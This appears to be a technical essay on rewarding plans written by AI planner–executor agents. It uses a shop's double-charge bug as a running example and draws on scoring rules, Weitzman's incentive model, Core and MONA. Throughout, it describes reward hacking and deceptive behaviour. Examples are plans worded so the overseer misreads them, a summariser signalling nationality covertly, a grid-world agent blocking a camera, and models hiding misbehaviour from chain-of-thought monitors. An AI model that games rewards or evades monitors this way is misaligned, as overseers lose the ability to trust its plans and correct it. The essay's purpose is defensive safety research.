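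A developer can estimate the ratio for an agent because a language model assigns a probability to everything it writes. The developer feeds the executor's recorded actions back to it, once with the plan and once without, and compares the probabilities. As with adherence scores, it is better to leave out the executor's commentary, which may only echo the plan. Grouping runs by the decision that matters, such as which module they change, also helps because any exact sequence of commands is very unlikely.

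#### Which runs count as "without the plan"

The ratio's denominator should depend on what the reader already expects. Suppose a planner writes the plan for the unusual route on every attempt at this bug. Measured against an executor with no plan, the plan adds 3.81 bits each time the executor follows it. But an engineer who has read several of these plans already expects the unusual route about 70% of the time, so another copy adds nothing for her.

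Mutual information requires the second comparison, which averages over the plans the planner tends to write. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) presents a method for getting models to explore different ways of reasoning. It avoids the simpler comparison, which uses a single pass without the extra text, because that gives a biased estimate of mutual information.

Comparing with no plan shows how much the plan changes the executor's behavior. Comparing with an average over plans shows what the plan adds for a reader who already knows the planner's habits, so a generic plan that never changes scores 0. But a planner that always writes the same excellent plan for a particular bug also scores 0, even though an engineer who doesn't know the planner that well would learn a lot from that plan.

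This suggests using the predictions that the actual reader can make. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares monitors that read a model's reasoning with monitors that read only its output. Reading the reasoning doesn't help a monitor with unlimited computing power, but it can help a practical one, because the model has already done some of the work that the monitor would otherwise have to do. The corresponding measure, V-information, counts only the information that a given class of predictors can extract. The engineer learns much more from the plan if she has ten minutes than if she has a week, in which she could perhaps work out from the code what the executor would do.

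#### A bonus for odd plans

Like the specificity score in bits, the log ratio favours rare choices whether or not they are good. In 100 earlier runs, the executor corrected the delivery calculation 60 times and hid the second charge only 10 times. If it would follow either plan 90% of the time, "correct the delivery calculation" scores 0.58 bits when followed and "hide the second charge" scores 3.17. The engineer does learn more from the second plan, since it warns her of something she would want to stop. But a planner rewarded for bits would have a reason to propose strange fixes because they are strange, so the measure needs to be combined with a reward for solving the task.

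### Scoring against a vacuous text

Researchers who study rationales, the texts in which a model explains its answer, had to deal with empty ones before the question arose for plans. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, start from the observation that a rationale can support an answer without explaining it. Asked where mushrooms stay fresh, a model might answer "refrigerator" and explain that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. They call such a text vacuous and use it as the baseline:

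REV = log P(answer | rationale and vacuous text) − log P(answer | vacuous text)

Chen and colleagues trained one model to estimate each probability. A positive score means the rationale adds something that supports the answer, zero means it adds nothing to the vacuous text, and a negative score means it doesn't support the answer. Two earlier measures, which count how much more often a model gets the answer right with the rationale, gave vacuous texts high scores, while REV gave them low ones, as its formula ensures. REV can give a high score to a good argument for a wrong answer, so Chen and colleagues recommend using it alongside accuracy.

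The equivalent for plans would be to compare the executor's performance when given the plan with its performance when given a restatement of the task, such as "stop charging customers twice". This would stop a planner from getting credit for repeating the customer's complaint in clearer words.

#### Leaked answers

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, showed that REV has a serious weakness. They scored rationales for a set of true-or-false questions with REV and with their own measure, RORA:

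| Rationale | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts, selected by people | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts, then the answer | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Only a statement of the answer | 0.147 | 0.038 |
| The question and answer combined into a statement | −0.005 | 0.043 |

The two columns use different scales, so only the order within each is meaningful. REV gave its highest score to a bare statement of the answer. RORA uses a small model to find the words that give the answer away, creates altered copies of each rationale in which those words point to other answers, and then trains the scoring model to ignore those words. RORA ranked rationales from four language models in the same order as human raters did, while REV put the weakest model first.

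Uplift has the same weakness. A planner that works out the whole patch can paste it into the plan, so the executor only has to copy it. As with other plans written after the diagnosis, this isn't always a fault, but it is if the planner took the answer from somewhere it shouldn't have, such as the hidden tests, or if the developer wants to know how well the planner guides an executor that does its own work. The executor may also struggle to reject a leaked answer that is wrong. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that a step that explicitly states a conclusion strongly influences later reasoning and the final answer.

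Vetzler and colleagues had a model write plans from finished solutions, telling it to keep the strategy and leave out the details. Han and colleagues stripped finished programs and final answers from the texts they used to train their quality model. That model's programming scores include a mark for not giving the solution away, but its mathematics scores do not. When the trained planners answered the mathematics problems alone, their average scores were within about a point of those of planner and executor together. This would be expected if the plans already contained most of the solution, but the planner and executor came from the same model family and would perform similarly anyway.

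Removing everything that hints at the answer doesn't work either. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies models that start from an outline and write reasoning for an answer they already know. If the outline doesn't guide the model towards the answer, it can become too generic to be useful, and the model goes back to relying on the answer. RORA's method would have the same problem with plans. "Correct the delivery calculation" gives away the answer if the difficult part is finding the fault, but training the scorer to ignore the word "delivery" would make it ignore the part of the plan that the executor needs.

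*Chart-RVR* (2025) scores rationales for questions about charts. Its measure is like REV but leaves out the vacuous text, and the reader is a much larger model. On one benchmark, the rationales from all three systems it tested made the larger model less certain of the right answer, perhaps because that model had memorised some of the questions. As with uplift, every text can look useless when the reader is strong.

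### Plans that the overseer misreads

All the measures so far assume that the executor and the overseer take the plan to mean the same thing. They may not, particularly if the planner learned to write plans from rewards based on the executor's behaviour. Suppose the plan is "simplify how the basket page shows delivery". The executor has come to treat this as an instruction to hide the second charge, and the engineer thinks it means tidying the layout. With invented numbers:

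| | Without the plan | With the plan | Bits when the executor hides the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the executor hides the charge | 0.10 | 0.95 | 3.25 |
| Probability the engineer gives to this | 0.10 | 0.02 | −2.32 |

The plan is very informative when measured on the executor. Uplift may also look excellent if the test only checks that the customer sees one charge. For the engineer, the plan is worse than having no plan, because it made her less likely to expect what happened.

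This can happen without anyone intending it. Farquhar and colleagues' summariser learned to signal nationality through its tone because a frozen model responded to it, and a planner could learn phrases that work on its executor in the same way. Freezing the executor, as EAGLET and TraceLift both do, doesn't prevent this, because the planner can still learn which wordings have an effect.

A developer can directly measure how much a plan tells the engineer by asking her to predict the run. Before it starts, she reads the task and gives probabilities for a few outcomes, such as which module will change and whether the second charge will still exist in the order record. She then reads the plan and gives new probabilities. The plan's informativeness for her, in bits, is the base-2 log of the ratio between the probability she gave the actual outcome after reading the plan and the one she gave before.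 A few dozen tasks would be enough to reveal a planner whose plans regularly mislead her, but not to rank two good planners.

Training needs far more judgements than an engineer can make, so a language model would have to make them instead. A model from the same family as the planner and the executor may correctly interpret their private wording and rate the plan as clear. A model that took no part in their training is safer, provided the developer regularly compares its predictions with those of the people who will approve the plans.

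## Reward rules that pay for adherence and content together

A developer who can measure how closely a run followed its plan, and how much the plan committed the executor to, still has to combine the two scores into one reward. Under some combination rules, an empty plan still gets the highest reward.

### Adding, multiplying and setting a minimum

Suppose a judge scores adherence and specificity from 0 to 1. Three simple rules are:

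sum = 0.7 × adherence + 0.3 × specificity

product = adherence × specificity

minimum = adherence if specificity is at least 0.5, otherwise 0

Here are the rewards they give four plans for the shop's double delivery charge. The numbers are invented, but the adherence scores for the second and third plans match those from the 100 runs described earlier.

| Plan | Adherence | Specificity | Sum | Product | Minimum |
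|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug as appropriate | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct the delivery or the discount calculation | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Correct the delivery calculation | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Correct the delivery calculation and change no other file | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Each rule gives the highest reward to a different plan. Adding the adherence and content scores gives the highest reward to the plan that allows either module. It also rewards the empty plan more than either plan that commits to the delivery calculation, because the empty plan's full adherence score makes up for its lack of content.

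Increasing the weight on specificity helps only up to a point. With equal weights, the empty plan earns 0.50 and "correct the delivery calculation" earns 0.55. But on a harder bug, where the executor manages to follow the specific plan only 30% of the time, that plan earns 0.40 and the empty plan again earns more. A planner trained with this rule could learn to write specific plans for easy bugs and vague ones for hard bugs, where the engineer has the most reason to read the plan.

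The product of adherence and specificity is zero for an empty plan, however well the executor follows it. Loosening a plan raises the product only if adherence grows by a larger factor than specificity shrinks. Going from the third plan in the table to the second multiplies adherence by 1.5 and specificity by 0.6, so the product falls by a tenth. If the developer adds a reward for solving the task, the specific plan still earns more at every weight, because it has both the higher product and the higher success rate (0.7, against 0.6 for the vague plan, as used earlier).

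The product also has weak spots. If the executor ignores every specific plan, those plans score 0, the same as an empty plan, so the reward doesn't favor them. Training the executor to follow supplied plans first, as PilotRL does, should help. Arbitrary detail is a bigger problem. A plan that names a test file basket_check_0417 and otherwise allows anything might score 1.00 for adherence and 0.95 for specificity. Its product of 0.95 is more than twice that of any plan in the table. The rule therefore works only if the specificity score covers the decisions the engineer cares about.

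A minimum also keeps out empty plans, but a planner that has reached it gains nothing by being more specific. In the table, the rule favours the plan that exactly meets the minimum. If the judge's marks vary with a standard deviation of 0.17, about the spread of the plan-quality judge in the Agent GPA framework, that plan passes only half the time and its average reward is 0.30. The most specific plan passes 96% of the time and averages 0.43. A noisy judge therefore encourages the planner to aim above the minimum, though it also passes the second plan about one time in eight. A fixed minimum is also unfair to a planner that can't yet know which module is at fault, unless the judge counts a conditional plan as specific.

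Developers' reward rules for plans and tool calls combine these elements. In *WebAnchor*, a judge scores the plan from 0 to 5 on each of goal alignment, coverage of subgoals, choice of tools, logical order, actionability and clarity, and the reward is the total divided by 30. The judge's instructions list vague phrases, such as "look it up", as a fault only under actionability. A plan that scored 1 for actionability and 5 for everything else would still get a reward of 0.87. A vague plan would probably lose marks for coverage too, because the judge looks for concrete steps there.

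In *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, Li, Hu and Wang (2025) check the format of a planner's record of tool calls before scoring the calls. The planner, which uses search and coding tools, gets −1 if the format is wrong. Otherwise, it earns a score for whether the calls were complete, minus penalties for repeated or faulty calls. The first check covers only form, so it works like the programs that check whether a plan has an entry in every field.

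### The plan as a forecast

A planner can also state its plan as a forecast, with a probability for each thing the executor might do. A scoring rule then scores the forecast against what the executor does. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by stating the probabilities they believe.

Suppose the planner can't predict whether a run on the shop's bug will correct the delivery calculation (60 runs in 100), correct the discount calculation (30) or hide the second charge (10). One possible rule sets the reward to the probability the planner gave to the outcome that occurred. Another, the logarithmic score, sets it to the base-2 log of that probability, so the reward is 0 if the planner gave that outcome 100% and negative otherwise.

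| Forecast for delivery, discount and hiding | Average probability given to what happened | Average log score | Bits above the even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.46 | −1.30 | 0.29 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.59 | −2.68 | −1.09 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.33 | −1.58 | 0 |

The first rule is improper because the planner scores higher by claiming to be almost sure of the most common outcome. An ordinary adherence reward has the same fault when the planner has to name one outcome. The honest forecast gets the best log score. The vague forecast scores lower because it gives too little information, and the overconfident one scores lower because it is badly wrong in 40 runs out of 100.

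This holds for any set of odds. If p is the true probability of each outcome and q is the planner's forecast, the average log score is

Σ p log₂ q = Σ p log₂ p − Σ p log₂ (p/q).

The planner can't change the first sum on the right, which depends only on how unpredictable the runs are. The second sum is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the planner scores best by stating the true odds. It can raise its score further by learning more. If reading the code lets it tell which kind of run is coming, it can put all its probability on the right outcome and score 0, which is 1.58 bits above the even split. The rule therefore rewards investigation, which an ordinary adherence reward does not.

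The overseer has to choose the list of outcomes, because a planner that writes its own list can choose a question it will always get right, such as whether the executor will open at least one file. The log score gives minus infinity to a planner that assigns zero probability to an outcome that then happens, so a developer may prefer a score based on squared errors, which is also proper but has a lowest possible value.

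A more serious weakness is that an executor that shares the reward can raise the score by becoming predictable. Suppose the shop has 100 similar bugs, and the fault is in the delivery module for 60, the discount module for 30 and the tax module for 10. An executor that always finds the right module fixes all 100, and a planner that hasn't read the code scores −1.30 on average. If the executor always edits the delivery module instead, the planner can predict this with certainty and score 0, but 40 bugs remain unfixed.

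If the reward is 1 for each fixed bug and w for each bit, the switch adds 1.30w per bug and subtracts 0.40, so it increases the total reward whenever w is above about 0.31. A developer can prevent this by giving the forecasting reward to the planner alone, but then the plan only predicts what the executor will do and doesn't guide it.

### Weitzman's bonus for ambitious targets

Soviet planners had a version of this problem, because factory managers knew the most about the work and also benefited from easy targets. Under the old system, managers earned a bonus for meeting a target, so they had a reason to persuade the ministry that their factories could produce very little. A reform that began in 1971 let each factory choose its own target and made the bonus depend on both the target and the result. The economist Martin Weitzman analyzed the incentives this created in *The new Soviet incentive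 model* (1976).

The planners first propose a tentative target and three rates. The factory then announces its own target, which can be higher or lower, and finally it produces something. Leaving out fixed amounts, the bonus is

β × target + α × (output − target) if output reaches the target

β × target − γ × (target − output) if it falls short.

The rates must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. An extra unit is therefore worth more if the factory promised it than if it arrives as a surprise, and falling short of a promise costs more than the promise earned. With α = 0.2, β = 0.5, γ = 0.8 and an output of 10, three targets give:

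| Target | Calculation | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 × 10 | 5.0 |
| 14 | 0.5 × 14 − 0.8 × 4 | 3.8 |

A manager who knows that the factory will produce 10 does best by saying so. If output is uncertain, consider raising the target by one small unit. When output turns out to be above the target, the increase earns β instead of α for that unit, a gain of β − α. When output falls short, the increase earns β and costs γ, a loss of γ − β. If m is the probability of missing the target, the manager should keep raising it until the gains and losses balance:

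(β − α)(1 − m) = (γ − β)m

m = (β − α) / (γ − α).

With the rates above, m = 0.3/0.6, or one half, so the best target is one the factory has an even chance of meeting. If β were 0.3 instead, m would be 0.1/0.6, about 17%, and the manager would announce a safer target. The planners can therefore decide how ambitious the targets will be without knowing what the factory can produce. Weitzman recommends setting β in proportion to the value of a unit promised in advance, α to the value of an unexpected unit, and γ to the cost of falling a unit short.

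The bonus can also be written as

β × output − (γ − β) × shortfall − (β − α) × excess,

where shortfall and excess measure how far output fell below or rose above the target. The last two terms penalise a poor forecast, much as a proper scoring rule does, and the first rewards the work itself. That first term matters when the same agent plans and acts. A factory that announces 6 and reliably produces 6 earns 3.0, while one that announces and produces 10 earns 5.0. Under the log score, both would get full marks for predictability.

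Weitzman also considers a factory that can raise its output through extra effort. If the effort for one more unit costs less than γ, the factory works harder whenever it would otherwise fall short of its announced target, so output ends up closer to the target. He treats this as an advantage because other factories can rely on the figure, but for an agent it is an advantage only if the target was worth reaching.

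The scheme could apply directly to the parts of an agent's plan that contain a number. Suppose ten tests fail and the agent says how many it will get to pass. If it gets eight to pass, then at the same rates it earns 4.0 if it promised eight, 3.4 if it promised ten and 3.1 if it promised five. The tests have to come from someone other than the agent, because an agent that writes its own can make them trivial. But most of what an engineer wants to know isn't a quantity. "Correct the delivery calculation" is not a larger or smaller target than "correct the discount calculation", so there is no target to raise.

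The other limit is what economists call the ratchet. Planners tend to base next year's target on this year's output, so a factory may hold back output to avoid a harder target. Weitzman leaves this out of his mathematics, but he expects the reform to make it less acute because it fixed the rates for five years at a time. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, a comment on Weitzman's article, began to analyse how planners and firms respond to each other over two periods. Grigoriadis states in lecture slides that letting factories choose their own targets did not work in practice, because planners raised the target in the next period.

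The ratchet may matter less in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each attempt separately, so an agent gets no reward for keeping later targets low. It could return if an agent remembers earlier tasks and has learned that good results lead to harder tasks.

### Giving trivial steps no weight

Empty content is also a problem for researchers who check long texts for factual errors. A common method splits a text into single claims, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. A text can get a high score on this measure, called factual precision, by making few or trivial claims. A biography of Joe Biden that only repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score.

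Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how easily a model can learn this. They trained a language model, Mistral-7B, to write biographies full of obvious statements, and another version to write repetitive ones. Then they added a filter, Core, between splitting the text and checking it. Core starts from a list of "bleached" claims that are true of nearly anyone, such as "this person exists". It weights each claim in the text by

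informativeness = −log P(claim | bleached claims),

so a claim that follows from "this person exists" has a weight near 0. A further version multiplies this by 1 if the claim is relevant to the task and 0 if it isn't, which makes it a working example of a product rule. Core then picks the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another, and only that set goes on to be checked. The figures show how the biographies scored on FActScore, a widely used measure of factual precision:

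| Biographies | Without Core | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Without the filter, the model that had learned to write uninformative text looked far more accurate than the ordinary one, but the filter reversed their order. GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, also scored 82.2% by writing uninformative biographies, and the filter cut its score to 0.68%.

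Core also penalizes a kind of hedging. A text that claims a coin will land heads and also claims it will land tails would normally get half marks. Core instead selects the combined claim that the coin lands both ways, which is false, so the text gets 0. A planner that listed a correction to every module as a separate step would be hedging in the same way.

To adapt this to plans, a developer could list bleached steps that nearly every run contains, such as reading some code or running a test, and weight each planned step by how much information it adds to them. In the five-step plan described earlier, the executor completes four easy steps and fails the correction. With invented weights of 0.1 bits for each easy step and 3 bits for the correction, adherence falls from 0.80 to 0.4/3.4, or about 0.12. If the planner splits the easy steps into sixteen and each still counts for 0.1 bits, the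 score rises to 0.35. Core's ban on claims that imply one another would prevent much of that rise, because the split steps often imply one another, as opening a file implies having found it.

Under this weighting, a planner can still get a perfect score by dropping the correction, because its four trivial steps then score 0.4/0.4 = 1. To prevent this, the developer has to delete steps below some minimum weight and give 0 to a plan with no steps left. DeepEval's metric would give that empty plan 1.

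Jiang and colleagues warn that Core won't stop every kind of manipulation, and that it depends on the models that judge whether one claim implies another. It also lowers the scores of honest texts. Scores for ordinary answers to medical questions fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, a larger drop than in the other subjects. The experiments tested texts designed to fool the older measures, but didn't include the harder test of training a model to raise its score with Core in place. Because Core gives surprising claims more weight, such a model might well learn to include surprising but irrelevant ones.

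In the 2025 experiments described earlier, training made answers more evasive, which is the failure Core was meant to catch. A small penalty for thin answers failed to prevent this. Weighting every claim is a stronger response because trivial claims then get no reward.

### Separate rewards for planner and executor

All of these rules try to make a reward shared by the planner and the executor safe. A developer could instead reward the executor for following the plan and the planner for something that an easy plan doesn't improve. One candidate is uplift, which EAGLET and TraceLift use to train planners. Another is the overseer's approval of the plan before the executor starts.

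MONA, the training method described earlier, works the second way. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Each step's reward is

r = immediate reward + approval,

where the overseer gives the approval before seeing the outcome. Training then adjusts each step using only that step's reward. In the formula for ordinary reinforcement learning, this means setting γ, the weight on later rewards, to 0. The agent can still act with the future in mind, but only to the extent that the overseer does.

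In this invented example, writing the plan is step one and carrying it out is step two. The overseer gives a specific plan 0.8 and a vague one 0.5. Later adherence is 0.6 for the specific plan and 1.0 for the vague one.

| Weight on later rewards | Credit for the specific plan | Credit for the vague plan |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| γ = 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| γ = 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The overseer, the judge and the plans are the same in every row. With γ at 1, the planner earns more by being vague, because it also receives the adherence reward. With γ at 0, it receives only the approval, so the specific plan earns more. The executor can still earn its full adherence reward in step two.

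Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of γ in a small grid world as well as with language models. The agent is meant to push one of two blocks into a hole, and it earns 1 for each block that goes in. A camera ends the game when it detects a block entering the hole. The agent can cheat by pushing one block in front of the camera, then putting both in the hole. An agent that learned from rewards many steps ahead blocked the camera, while one that learned only from the next reward plus approval pushed in a single block.

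In that experiment, the approval came from a calculation that had the intended solution built in. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do well, but when it looked too far ahead, it cheated again. Even with a lot of noise, they could still find a setting in between that worked. For planners, this suggests that when the judge of plans is poor, developers may be tempted to give some credit from later steps, and that if they do, they should keep it small.

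Rewarding uplift doesn't fit MONA, because uplift depends on what happens when an executor uses the plan. Farquhar and colleagues warn against approval based on such outcomes because of what their loan summariser learned to do, and a planner rewarded for uplift could likewise learn wordings that mislead the engineer. Uplift does identify plans that look sensible but don't help, which approval in advance may miss. Combining the two is reasonable only if the developer also checks that people still read the plans correctly.

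Approval can also be gamed. A planner has an incentive to make its plan look good to the overseer, for instance by confidently naming a module before reading the code. Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step reward hacking and say that MONA doesn't prevent it. They note that the problem can get worse if the agent argues for its action before the overseer scores it. They advise dividing the work into the largest steps that an overseer can still judge accurately, which for a plan might mean approving one decision at a time.

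If a planner's last ten confident plans were wrong, an overseer would sensibly give the next one a lower mark. Her approval would then depend a little on outcomes, which MONA tries to avoid. But she would be judging from a record over many tasks, which is much harder for a planner to manipulate within a single run than the result of that run.

WebAnchor also separates the credit, but one model plays both parts and is trained in two stages. The first stage adjusts only the words of the plan, using the judge's six marks. The second rewards only the final answer. To justify this attention to the plan, the researchers took questions that the model sometimes answered correctly, held the first step fixed and ran eight more attempts from it. Attempts that started from a wrong first step succeeded less often, by 24% to 31% depending on the benchmark.

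The executor therefore seems to depend on the plan even without a reward for following it, though the experiment doesn't show whether it followed the plan step by step. These are the shares of questions that the largest model answered correctly on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take long web searches:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on final answers | 44.0% |
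| Judge's marks for the plan only | 42.0% |
| Two stages, with final answers rewarding the plan | 43.3% |
| Two stages, with the judge's marks rewarding the plan | 46.0% |

Rewarding plan quality alone produced plans that scored higher on coverage, alignment and efficiency than those from ordinary training, but led to slightly worse answers. It helped only when the second stage then trained the rest of the run. The gains are small, and the paper's own text gives the first figure as 42.0%, so a difference of two points warrants some caution.

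Work by Li and colleagues supports the idea that a planner's work can be easier to judge than the final answer. They compared two automatic rewards with people's labels of 925 runs as correct or incorrect. A judge of the final answer agreed with people 65.3% of the time, while a judge of whether the tool calls had gathered everything necessary agreed 74.6% of the time. Trained with the second reward, an eight-billion-parameter planner paired with an untrained model that wrote the answers got 51.6% right on a set of Chinese factual questions, against 45.2% for the same model trained on final answers. The judge sees the calls only after the planner has made them, so it doesn't approve them in advance, but the results show that the planner can be rewarded without waiting for the final answer.

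Splitting the credit works cleanly when planner and executor are separate models. If one model does both jobs, as in WebAnchor, the developer can apply each reward to the right words, but both rewards update the same weights. A model trained as executor to follow plans closely might therefore drift towards writing plans that are easy for it to follow, even though nothing rewards it for this. Developers could check for this with little effort by tracking how specific its plans are during training.

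### Leaving the plan unrewarded

The remaining option is to not reward the plan's text at all and use the plan only to monitor the agent. The case for this comes mainly from work on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. If training punishes a model for what its reasoning contains, the model may learn to keep misbehaving but leave the evidence out of its reasoning.

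In an example with invented numbers, a developer runs the agent 1,000 times on the shop's code, and it hides a charge in 10 of those runs.

| | No reward on the plan | Penalty for plans that mention hiding a charge |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that hide a charge | 10 | 10 |
| Of those, runs whose plan mentions it | 8 | 1 |
| Other runs flagged by mistake | 20 | 2 |
| Runs flagged in total | 28 | 3 |

The engineer now catches one bad run where she used to catch eight, although the drop of almost 90% in alarms looks like progress.

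According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI recommended on 29 September 2026 that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach models to evade monitors. It also recommended storing transcripts where nobody can alter them afterwards, which would help expose plans rewritten after the fact. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and the rule about graders concerns reasoning, so extending it to plans is an inference.

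Keeping graders away from the text is difficult. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines an OpenAI report that graders accidentally scored chains of thought in some of the training for recent models. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this did not damage monitorability. OpenAI's own study also finds that reinforcement learning at the current frontier scale does not appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully. The danger is plausible, but the measured damage so far is small. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company evaluates monitorability both during training and before release.

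In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly reversed the sign of the penalty for mentioning nationality, so the summariser earned a reward for mentioning it. The summariser still left it out and signalled it indirectly. They think the model was already inclined to avoid the subject before training. A text can therefore hide what an agent is doing even when openness isn't penalised, and leaving a plan unrewarded doesn't guarantee that it is honest.

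A plan also differs from private reasoning in that an engineer is supposed to approve it and rely on it, which weakens the case against rewarding it. If nothing rewards clarity, the plan may become notes that only the executor can use. The executor may also drop the plan as soon as it becomes inconvenient if adherence isn't rewarded, and earlier results suggest that agents often do.

Whether a plan goes unrewarded is also a matter of degree. Even if no grader reads the plan, a reward for the right answer reinforces everything the model wrote before it, including the plan, unless the developer excludes those words from training. A developer who trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that sets off the fewest alarms has also rewarded evasion, even if the reward formula doesn't include it.

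One compromise is to have the model reason in a text that no grader sees, then write a plan that the overseer approves and the executor earns a reward for following. The engineer can then compare the two. If the model reasons that hiding the second charge is the quickest way to satisfy the customer, but writes "simplify how the basket page shows delivery" in its plan, she has found the problem before the agent edits anything. This depends on the reasoning staying candid while training shapes the plan. Since one model writes both, habits learned in the plan could spread to the reasoning. A developer would have to keep testing for that, for example by planting tasks with a tempting shortcut and checking how often the reasoning still mentions it.
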